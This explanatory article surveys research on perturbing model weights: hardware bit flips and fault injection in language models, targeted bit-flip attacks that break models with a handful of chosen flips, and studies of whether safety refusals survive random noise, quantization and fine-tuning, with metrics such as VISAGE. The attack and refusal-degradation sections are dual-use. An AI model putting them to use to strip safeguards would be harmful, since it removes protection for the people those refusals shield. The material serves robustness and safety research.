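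How much computation Mure saves depends on how late in the network the first change occurs. In a network with ten layers that each take the same amount of computation, a mutation confined to one random layer lets the program skip 45% of the work on average. If the mutation affects three random layers, the average drops to 17.5%, because the earliest of the three is usually near the input. Ghanbari and colleagues observed the same trend, although Mure still saved more than 20% when they mutated 5% of the neurons. Gaussian noise on every weight also changes the first layer, so there is no shared computation to store and each noised model has to run in full.

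## Hardware faults and random bit flips

Fault injection imitates a physical process, unlike the mutation operators in the previous section. Engineers flip bits in a running network to reproduce errors that occur spontaneously in hardware, for example when a high-energy particle strikes a memory cell. They call these one-off errors soft errors because the chip remains intact.

### Why the position of the flipped bit matters

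A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. The float16 format, which many language models use, has 16 bits: one for the sign $s$, five for the exponent $e$ and ten for the fraction $m$. Except at the extremes of the range, a stored weight is

$$w=(-1)^s\times2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

The nearest available value to a weight of 0.02 is 0.020004, which has $s=0$, $e=9$ and $m=287$. Bit 0 is the lowest bit of the fraction, and bit 15 is the sign. The table shows what this weight becomes when one bit flips.

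| Flipped bit | Part of the number | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.01999 |
| 9 | Highest bit of the fraction | 0.0278 |
| 10 | Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.0100 |
| 13 | Second-highest bit of the exponent | 0.000078 |
| 14 | Highest bit of the exponent | 1,311 |
| 15 | Sign | −0.0200 |

Flipping bit 13 shrinks the weight to nearly zero, which a large network can usually tolerate. Flipping bit 14 almost always multiplies the weight by 65,536, because that bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2. That range includes practically all the weights of a typical language model. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in 16, so eleven random flips in different weights have a 51% chance of hitting it at least once.

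These odds differ for other number formats. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, and flipping the highest turns 0.02 into about 6.8 × 10³⁶. The same flip in a 32-bit floating-point number has the same effect, but a random flip hits that bit only one time in 32. Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent, so in the earlier example with weights from −0.1 to 0.1, a single flip could move a weight by at most about 0.1. A report that a model survived random bit flips therefore means little unless it states the number format.

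### One flip and two flips in the same weight

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a DeepSeek chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. In the main experiments, they flipped one random bit in a weight or an activation, let the model answer one question, and then restored the model. They did this ten times per question, on 13 benchmarks covering reasoning, multilingual questions, mathematics and programming. The models always output the most likely next token, so that any change in an answer would come from the fault.

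Phi's average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks was about 65.5% without faults and 63.97% with one flipped weight bit, present from the start of prompt processing. Memory protection can often correct a single flipped bit, so Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same weight. Accuracy then fell to 61.92%, a loss of 3.6 points compared with 1.6 for the single flip.

Because each trial has its own flip, very different outcomes can produce the same average. An average drop of 1.6 points in accuracy could mean that every flip made the model slightly worse, or that about one flip in 40 left it unable to answer anything and the others had no effect.

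The results by bit position favour the second explanation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 84.00% without faults and 62.79% when the program flipped bit 14. Flips at other positions gave between 80.46% and 92.89%. The upper figure is suspicious, because damage should not raise accuracy by nine points, but accuracy is much lower for bit 14 than for its neighbours, and the other two models show a gap there too. These flips were in activations, not stored weights. A flip changes a number in the same way in both, but a damaged activation affects only one step of the calculation.

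Huang and colleagues also used activation faults to compare layers. A language model is a stack of similar units called transformer blocks, and Phi has 32. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 81.3–82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2–80.4% with faults in the last three. They attribute this to later blocks partly correcting earlier errors, which leaves few blocks to correct an error near the end. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the matrix that compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one, where faults reduced BoolQ accuracy from 84.0%, 82.1% and 85.0% in the three models to 76.8%, 72.1% and 74.6%. The matrix that expands the list was the least sensitive. They infer that compression concentrates an error while expansion dilutes it, but they compared only a few kinds of component, which differ in more than their dimensions.

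A flipped weight affects the whole answer, so it matters more in long answers. On HumanEval, which tests whether models can write working programs, the three models averaged 42.4% without faults. An activation fault while the model was processing the prompt lowered this to 40.2%, and a weight fault lowered it to 38.2%. Faults can also change behaviour in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault.

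A larger relative of Phi tolerated weight faults better. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. One weight flip lowered its ARC score by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary Phi, because many flips landed in experts that the model didn't use for the question.

### Faults inside the processor

Flipping stored weights misses many of the faults that can occur in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead flipped bits in registers, the small stores that hold the numbers an instruction is about to use. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, with 4,000 runs per model and one to eight flips per run.

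A run could finish with the correct output, crash, or finish with an output that differed in at least one token. Chai and colleagues call the last outcome silent data corruption, because nothing warns the user. With one flip, 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a changed output, averaged over the six models. With eight flips, 85.6% did. If each flip had an independent 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the figure for eight would be

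$$1-(1-0.217)^8\approx86\%,$$

so the flips seem to act almost separately rather than compounding one another.

Crashes became the most common abnormal outcome as the number of flips grew. A GPU constantly calculates memory addresses, and a flipped bit can make the program access an address that doesn't exist. A test that only changes weights cannot reproduce these crashes. Chai and colleagues also traced 200 silent corruptions to their causes. Numerical errors accounted for 89%, and the other 11% came from reading from or writing to the wrong place in memory. In one numerical error, a single flip turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

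Bit position again made a large difference. In these 32-bit registers, flips in bits 0 to 12 silently changed the output in fewer than 1% of runs. Flips of bit 30, the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, did so in up to 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. Flips of bit 31, the sign bit, did so far less often. Crashes were spread much more evenly across bit positions, because an address has no exponent and flipping any of its bits can make it invalid.

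The finding that the last blocks are the most sensitive did not generalize. In the larger Llama model, the first layer had an error rate close to 30%, and the deeper layers were much more robust. In the Qwen models, the error rate stayed below 5% for most layers, with isolated peaks in later layers. Which layers are sensitive seems to depend on the model and the kind of fault, so an engineer can't decide which layers to protect from another model's results.

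Chai and colleagues also compared tasks and found that faults affected school mathematics questions less than summarisation or predicting ordinary text. But the injection method is so slow that they used only one question or passage from each benchmark, which is too few to rank the tasks.

### Rare collapses

Averages are least informative when nearly all draws are harmless and a few are disastrous. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found this pattern in OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta whose weights they stored as 8-bit integers. In each draw, every bit of the weights in the model's linear layers had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Those layers have about 85 million weights, so a draw flipped roughly 200,000 bits.

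Liu and Chen measured the damage by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A model that always gave equal probability to 20 possible next tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Liu and Chen counted a perplexity above 100 as a collapse. Of 500 draws, 26 (5.2%) collapsed, and the worst reached 6,442. Most of the others had a perplexity close to the undamaged model's, despite their 200,000 flipped bits.

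To find the cause, they took some of the collapsed draws, narrowed down the list of flipped bits, and flipped the remaining candidates one at a time in an undamaged copy of the network. In some cases, flipping a single bit reproduced the collapse. The bits they traced belonged to weights that multiply the same activation, which reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in one of these weights therefore has about 30 times the effect of the same error in a weight that multiplies a neighbouring activation.

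The collapse rate gives a rough idea of how many such bits there are. Suppose every collapse comes from a single critical bit, and the model has $K$ of them. Then

$$1-(1-0.0003)^K=0.052,\qquad K\approx178.$$

Fewer than 200 critical bits among 680 million would therefore be enough to explain the results. A random flip would hit one of them about once in four million tries, so a test that flips one bit at a time could run for a very long time without finding any.

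Liu and Chen repeated the scan on four larger models with 1,000 seeds each. The table shows how easily a test with fewer seeds would miss the collapses they found. If a share $q$ of all draws makes the model collapse, a test with $n$ seeds misses every collapse with probability $(1-q)^n$.

| Model | Draws that collapsed | Chance that 5 seeds miss them | Chance that 20 seeds miss them | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing one |
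|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26 of 500 | 77% | 34% | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 of 1,000 | 84% | 50% | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 of 1,000 | 99% | 96% | 1,497 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 of 1,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 2,995 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 of 1,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 2,995 |

The last three rows are rough estimates, because one collapse in 1,000 draws is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed 34 times as often as Llama-2-7B, although both models have about 7 billion weights and each draw flipped about 15.6 million bits in either one. That gap is much too large to be chance, so size alone does not determine how common the critical bits are.

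The mean or median over seeds alone describes such results badly. In the OPT-125M scan, the single worst draw raises the mean perplexity over 500 draws by about 13, while the median would look the same if the 26 collapses had not happened. The share of draws beyond a stated limit and the worst value are more informative together.

These rates are for bit flips in 8-bit weights at a deliberately high error rate, and they do not transfer directly to Gaussian noise. With any kind of noise, however, five or twenty seeds are too few to rule out a failure that occurs in one draw in 20.

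Liu and Chen also tested their explanation by removing the large activations. Before storing the weights, they applied a rotation to the activations and the opposite rotation to the weights. This leaves the layer's calculation the same apart from rounding, but spreads each large activation over many smaller ones. With the same 1,000 seeds, none of the four larger models collapsed, and the highest perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 32,500 to 8.4. A rotation that other researchers had designed to make 8-bit and smaller formats more accurate worked equally well. This is good evidence that large activations turn a minor fault into a collapse. It doesn't show that the rotation reduces the risk to zero, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, because 1,000 draws without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 0.3%.

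### Random flips and chosen flips

An attacker with write access to the weights can choose damaging bits to flip instead of relying on chance. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random and chosen flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights took up 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, the accuracy of guessing among the 1,000 possible labels. With floating-point weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of one random weight was enough to break the network.

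In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) extended the comparison to language models that reason step by step. They flipped either sign bits or the highest exponent bits and measured accuracy on 50 competition mathematics questions. The table gives the sign-bit results, with the random and chosen flips taken from the same layers.

| Model | No flips | Random sign flips | Chosen sign flips |
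|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% after 27 flips | 0% after 2 flips |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% after 100 flips | 4% after 28 flips |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% after 100 flips | 0% after 17 flips |

With 50 questions, each answer is worth two points, so the random flips reduced the number of correct answers by only one to four, which could be chance. The chosen flips produced endless repetitions of one sentence rather than slightly wrong solutions. Random flips of the highest exponent bit were again far more harmful than random sign flips, and a single such exponent flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%.

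Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, the type that tolerated random weight faults better in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Idle experts protect against random bit flips because most of the flips land in them, but they did not protect Qwen3-30B-A3B against two well-placed flips.

The contrast is even sharper in Liu and Chen's models. Randomly flipping hundreds of thousands or millions of bits usually did little harm, while 2 to 18 chosen flips pushed each of eight unprotected models past a perplexity of 100. Rotation helped here too, but less completely. The protected OPT-125M lasted for 79 chosen flips, and most of the others survived all 100 that were tried. Theory predicts such a gap, since for small changes the worst direction is about √d times as damaging as a typical one. But bit flips are not small changes, and part of the gap comes from a few weights that multiply very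 large activations.

### What operators have observed in deployed hardware

In data centres, silent data corruption usually means that a processor returns wrong results without warning from the hardware. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports from Google, Meta and Alibaba that they have all observed it at scale. It caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and occurred every week or two while Google trained Gemini. These figures include only corruption that somebody noticed, so the true frequency is probably higher.

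The faults behind these reports differ from most injected ones. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes growing evidence from large training runs that these faults come from permanent or marginal defects in chips. Such defects cause small numerical errors that disturb the gradients and weights without triggering an alarm. A marginal defect may appear only under certain operating conditions. The injection experiments described here instead use one-off flips at random locations. A chip that repeats the same error could do more harm, or a different kind of harm, than the same number of scattered flips.

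The pattern of corrupted bits may also differ. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* criticises software fault injectors for using hypothetical patterns. It reports a simulation of a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, which took three million simulator-hours, and measures how often one fault changes several bits of a number and how errors cluster among calculations that the GPU performs together. Independent single-bit flips do not reproduce either effect.

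Random weight flips are a closer match for soft errors in memory without error correction. Some GPUs lack full error correction, and Chai and colleagues point to satellites, where radiation makes soft errors more likely. Even for satellites, the error rate in Liu and Chen's scan is a stress-test level, not an estimate of the actual rate. Reloading the weights from an undamaged file repairs a flipped bit in memory, but not a defective arithmetic unit. If the corruption occurred during training, the saved weights already include its effects.

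## Whether language models keep refusing harmful requests under weight noise

The bit-flip experiments mostly measured accuracy, but damage to the weights can also change which requests a model refuses. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. This training usually comes late and changes the weights only slightly. If random changes of similar size undid it, a faulty chip or a compressed weight file could make a model unsafe even with no attacker involved.

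### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues looked for such failures with the layer-normalised noise described earlier. Here α is the fraction of its own length by which each layer moves:

1. They pick one random direction and move the weights along it in 20 steps, from α = −0.5 to 0.5.
2. At each step, they give the altered model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The model always picks the most likely next token.
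3. A program searches the answers for typical refusal phrases. The attack success rate is the share of answers that contain none.

Peng and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. In all four, the attack success rate stayed close to its original value while the perturbation size α was small, then rose almost like a step until refusals had collapsed. They call the flat region the safety basin. They found the same shape with two random directions at once, with a second set of prohibited requests, and with answers judged by Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion version.

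Capability changed more gradually. Peng and colleagues measured Llama 2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, along one random direction. The curves differed by subject, and on US foreign policy the model scored slightly higher at α = 0.15 than with its original weights. They take the contrast between safety and capability as evidence that the basin is specific to safety. But part of the contrast could come from the measures used, because an attack success rate can go from 0% to 100%, while a score on four-option questions has little room to fall before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing.

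### One number for the basin

Peng and colleagues summarise the curve with a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-a,\,a)}\bigl[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\bigr],\qquad S(\alpha)<S_{\max}.$$

$S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate in percent, $S_{\max}$ is 100 and $a$ is 0.5. The score is an average over three random directions, because adding more barely changed it.

Read literally, the condition on the right leaves out steps where every attack succeeds. If the attack success rates at five steps are 100, 10, 0, 10 and 100, this raises the score from 56, the average margin over all five steps, to 93. A narrow basin with steep walls could then score as high as a wide one. This reading fits Peng and colleagues' description of VISAGE as an average depth, and they leave measures of width to future work.

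| Model | VISAGE | Attack success rate without noise, 520 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, with Llama 2's system prompt | 90.40 | 0.38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 0.19% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 2.5% |

Elsewhere, Peng and colleagues give Vicuna's score as 73.26. Vicuna's two scores differ by more than the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral do, so a difference of three or four points means little.

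The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the system prompt lowered an older Mistral model's score from 74.11 to 20.78, so VISAGE measures a model together with its instructions, not the weights alone.

### What researchers have used the basin for

Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE to predict how easily fine-tuning would break a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. Vicuna had the lower VISAGE score, so the order matches the prediction, but two models are too few to show that the score is predictive. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples together, both models still refused nearly all harmful requests.

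Later studies measured VISAGE after fine-tuning on harmless data, which can also weaken refusals. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. The resulting model scored 21.1, compared with 28.8 and 32.1 for two existing protective methods and 56.1 for the repair method they propose. The repair adjusts the fine-tuned weights to raise the loss on harmful text while limiting the effect on ordinary tasks. They report no score for the model before fine-tuning.

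*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives VISAGE scores before and after fine-tuning two models on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each example produced. The table lists each VISAGE score followed by the attack success rate without noise.

| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 78.5, 2.1% | 67.7, 3.2% |
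| Largest gradients | 48.8, 18.4% | 48.9, 15.1% |
| Random choice | 57.0, 12.7% | 52.8, 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 65.5, 5.8% | 59.3, 4.9% |

The two columns of figures show much the same pattern within each model, because VISAGE includes performance at and near the original weights. But VISAGE also reflects how well a model tolerates noise. If training on the large-gradient examples had raised Qwen's attack success rate by the same 16.3 points at every α, VISAGE would have fallen by about 16 points. It fell by 29.7 points, so the fine-tuned model also tolerated noise less well.

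The 2025 and 2026 scores are on different scales. The 2026 study averages over 100 directions and sets the range of α separately for each model, while the 2025 study uses −0.5 to 0.5 throughout.

A wide basin is also weak evidence that refusals will survive deliberate changes such as fine-tuning, which doesn't move the weights in a random direction. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe responses by their activations, then ranked neurons by how closely their output weights matched the classifier's direction. Perturbing the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety training loss. Perturbing the same number of random neurons accounted for far less.

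### Evidence that refusals are fragile

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring result in *Aligned but Fragile*. They added Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and separately tested quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

Quantization also perturbs weights, but deterministically. Four-bit quantization allows only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −0.1 to 0.1, neighbouring values are 0.0133 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.0067. The root-mean-square change is about 0.0038, the same as for Gaussian noise with that standard deviation. Practical methods often use a separate range for each small group of weights, which makes the errors smaller.

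Liu and colleagues used requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. The HarmBench classifier is a language model that classifies whether an answer carries out the harmful request. Llama Guard 3 labels the text as safe or unsafe. The third method checks only whether the answer opens with a refusal phrase. The last three columns below give the attack success rate by each method. Accuracy is the average over 11 ordinary tasks.

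| Model and change | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
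| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| **Qwen2-7B-Instruct** | 7.6 | 68.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 10.0 | 65.0% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| Noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% |
| Noise, σ = 2 | 22.1 | 59.6% | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 8.0 | 66.2% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 3,232 | 31.3% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 100% |

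For Llama-3, every change raised the attack success rate by all three measures. The results for Qwen2 were mixed. Storing Qwen2's weights in 4 bits didn't raise the rate by any measure, and at σ = 2 the HarmBench classifier classified fewer answers as harmful than it did without noise.

The Llama-3 figures for weight noise may also depend on the particular random draw. All nine correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 300, as expected from a single draw at each noise level. Several of the Qwen2 figures do not, which suggests they are averages over several draws.

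### The proposed remedy

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals more robust in two stages. They first trained the model for 100 steps on safety examples with ordinary gradients. They then took ten steps that estimate the gradient from noised copies of the model:

$$g=\frac{L(\theta+\beta v)-L(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

Here $v$ is a random direction and β is a small distance. The program measures the loss on both sides of the current weights and moves them towards the side with the lower loss. Because it measures the loss only on noised copies, it should tend to find weights for which nearby weights also have low loss. In one version, it updated only the layers where noise and quantization had weakened refusals most.

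| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, σ = 2 | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| After 100 ordinary steps | 12.0% | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| After 10 more noise-based steps, all layers | 12.0% | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| After 10 more noise-based steps, selected layers | 10.7% | 9.7% | 15.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement under weight noise came from the ordinary training. It lowered the undamaged model's attack success rate and, by two of the three measures, at least halved the amount by which noise raised that rate. The noise-based steps on all layers changed nothing at σ = 2.

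They seemed to help more with 4-bit weights, where the HarmBench rate fell from 21.0% to 9.0% after the ordinary steps and to 6.7% after the noise-based ones. But the difference between 9.0% and 6.7% is only seven requests, and the ten steps hardly altered the model, whose perplexity went from 9.4069 to 9.4067. A few weights rounding to different values might explain that difference.

### Do the two findings conflict?

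Both studies tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but their results are hard to compare because they report noise on different scales. Peng and colleagues give distances as a fraction of each layer's length, while Liu and colleagues give σ as 1, 1.5 or 2 without a unit. Taken literally, these values can't be the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. If typical weights are around 0.02, as in the earlier 7-billion-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would be 50 times as large as the weights, yet perplexity rose by only about a quarter. If the unit were thousandths, which is only a guess, σ = 2 would correspond to an α of about 0.1.

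Even within *Aligned but Fragile*, the same σ may not represent the same amount of noise. Two versions of Qwen2 that were nearly identical before noise was added had perplexities of 22.5 and 12.4 at σ = 2.

The studies also used different requests. Before any noise, Llama-3 failed to refuse 0.38% of the AdvBench requests in one study and 13.3% of the HarmBench requests in the other, although both studies detected refusals by looking for refusal phrases. Peng and colleagues also gave the model Llama 2's system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, whereas Liu and colleagues mention no system prompt.

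Some of the disagreement may arise because small increases are hard to see. With 80 requests, the three-point rise that Liu and colleagues found at σ = 1 would be two or three extra answers, and would look flat on a chart running from 0% to 100%. The 15-point rise at σ = 2 would be visible, at 12 extra answers.

The shapes are harder to reconcile, since Liu and colleagues found a gradual rise instead of a step. A mixed set of requests could produce a gradual rise if some refusals fail under less noise than others. Liu and colleagues may also have tested too little noise to reach a step. Without a shared unit of distance, nobody can tell whether σ = 2 lies inside the basin, on its edge or beyond it.

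Noise can also strengthen refusals, depending on the requests. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreaks, prompts that attackers had designed to get past the refusals of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Four of the six prompts worked on the original Llama 2, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted them much better. An attacker could respond by designing prompts against several perturbed copies at once.

### Noise in activations

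Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer rather than to the weights. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge the models' answers to harmful requests. Harmful outputs increased in most of the models tested, by up to 27% (p < 0.001, 12 trials).

The results are significant partly because Shahani and Scheutz searched for noise levels that changed the score significantly while leaving the text readable, and then reported results at those levels. They found no such level for Qwen 2.5, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output as the noise grew.

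They claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, based on an experiment in which they varied how long they trained a small Gemma model on school mathematics, not on refusals. They also report that reasoning held up well, based on a model that solved 4 of 15 competition problems without noise and an average of 3.8 at σ = 0.006. At σ = 0.008 the average fell to 0.8. That model already complied with 71% of the harmful requests without noise, so its results can't establish whether reasoning survives more noise than refusals do.

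None of this is direct evidence about weight noise. When a layer multiplies its activations $x$ by a weight matrix, weight noise $\sigma E$ adds an error of $\sigma Ex$ to the output. The matrix $E$ stays the same for every token, so similar activations receive similar errors. Shahani and Scheutz drew new noise on every forward pass, so a 200-token answer involved about 200 independent disturbances in each layer, any of which could derail it. A model with noised weights has one fixed distortion, which may happen to leave refusals intact. The noise levels aren't directly comparable either, because the error from weight noise grows with the norm of $x$.

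### Lost refusals or general failure

A noised model that stops refusing may have lost its safety training specifically, or it may be failing at everything. A keyword search for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack because gibberish contains no such phrases. With 4-bit weights and activations, the search found no refusals from Qwen2, but the model's perplexity was 3,232 and it could no longer produce normal text. The HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers in its output.

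Llama Guard 3 labelled 72.3% of the same outputs unsafe. This makes Peng and colleagues' check with Llama Guard 2 less reassuring, though the two versions may treat gibberish differently. Keyword searches can also overcount refusals. The original Llama 2, which had no safety training, sometimes repeated the system prompt when Peng and colleagues gave it the chat model's prompt format, and the search counted the repeated words as a refusal.

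The most useful control is therefore a judge that checks whether the answer provides what the harmful request asked for. Noise at σ = 2 raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers by 6 points and lowered Qwen2's by about 5, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. The other measures show a rise of 14 or 15 points for Llama-3. After the 100 ordinary training steps, Llama-3 at σ = 3 had a perplexity of 64. Llama Guard 3 then classified 38.0% of its answers as unsafe, compared with 11.3% for the HarmBench classifier. This gap would be expected if many of the unsafe-looking answers were useless.

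Another control is to give the same noised copy some harmless questions. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2's text stayed fluent up to an α of about 0.4 in either direction, even where the attack success rate was high. They also print answers to two prompts along one random direction:

| α | Simple arithmetic problem | Request for a tutorial on spreading viruses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
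| −0.25 | Correct | Begins to comply |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At −0.25 the model had lost this refusal but could still do the arithmetic, while at 0.25 it still refused but could no longer do the arithmetic. Refusals can therefore fail separately from other abilities, but two prompts are too few to tell how often this happens.

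Comparing perturbations that do similar general damage gives stronger evidence. Quantizing Llama-3's weights to 4 bits harmed its perplexity and accuracy slightly less than noise at σ = 1 did, but raised its HarmBench rate by 10.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the noise. If refusals failed only because the model got worse overall, the noise should have harmed them at least as much. Quantization therefore seems to have damaged Llama-3's refusals in particular, although it had no such effect on Qwen2.

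Neither study reports a control test of other behaviour learned in the same late stage of training, such as following a requested format. If that behaviour broke down at the same noise level as refusals, the weakness would be general to late training rather than specific to refusals.

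## Random perturbations that improve a model

Adding noise to a model's weights sometimes raises its score. In the safety-basin experiments, one slightly perturbed copy of Llama 2 did better on an exam subject than the original. Gan and Isola searched for such improvements systematically and found that they are common near the weights of large models.

### How often noise helps

They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In the earlier 7-billion-weight example, noise of this scale is a quarter of the weights' standard deviation. They then measured the solution density,

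$$\delta(m)=P\bigl[S(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\ge S(\theta)+m\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the score on a task and $m$ is a margin. If δ is 0.1 for a margin of five points, one random draw in ten raises the score by at least five points.

Gan and Isola made 500 noised copies of each model and tested them on tasks including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On GSM8K, none of the smallest model's copies scored as well as the original, while 64% of the largest model's copies did. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

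These shares are less striking than they look because they count ties. If noise changed only a few answers, correcting as many as it spoiled on average, at least half of the noised models would match or beat the original. The rise to 60% or 64% may therefore mainly show that large models tolerate this much noise. Solution density also rose with model size when a gain was required, such as 5%. Noise tolerance alone explains that less easily, though some barely damaged copies will exceed a small margin by luck.

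Gan and Isola also tested whether the same noised models do well on every task. They ranked 500 of them on each of seven tasks, computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and subtracted the average correlation from 1. The resulting score is 0 if the rankings agree completely and 1 if a model's rank on one task has no relation to its rank on another. The score rose steadily with model size. They conclude that the noised models are specialists that improve on some tasks and get worse on others.

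But rankings produced by chance would also give a value of 1. The value would be above 1 if gains on one task tended to come with losses on another. In a small model, noise that ruins a copy ruins it for every task, which makes the rankings agree. Part of the rise with size could therefore again come from large models' tolerance of noise.

A much smaller experiment suggests where the improvements come from. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves and made 1,000 noised copies with σ = 0.002. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and steps, the copies continued a given line in many different ways, and the best followed it much more closely than the original. After training on lines alone, the original was already almost perfect and noise could not improve it. Without any training, the noise hardly changed the output. Noise seems to help when training has left a model able to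 produce several behaviours and the original doesn't reliably produce the right one. In the abstract of the conference version, Gan and Isola accordingly link low solution density to insufficient training as well as small model size.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned these observations into a method called RandOpt, which adapts a model to a task without computing any gradients:

1. Draw $N$ seeds, assign each a noise scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and make a noised model from each.
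2. Score every noised model on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the $K$ models with the best scores.
4. Give each new question to all $K$ models and return the most common answer.

The main experiments used $N = 5{,}000$ and $K = 50$. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the original model and of the vote of 50 on Countdown, GSM8K, the competition mathematics set MATH-500 and the programming set MBPP.

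| Model | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1 → 8.4 | 39.9 → 54.1 | 19.8 → 35.3 | 30.9 → 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0 → 58.4 | 79.8 → 87.1 | 58.6 → 68.7 | 69.5 → 75.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, before instruction training | 9.8 → 30.2 | 78.5 → 85.0 | 31.3 → 59.3 | 29.1 → 40.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 64.8 → 85.0 | 82.9 → 89.5 | 60.6 → 73.7 | 65.9 → 75.1 |
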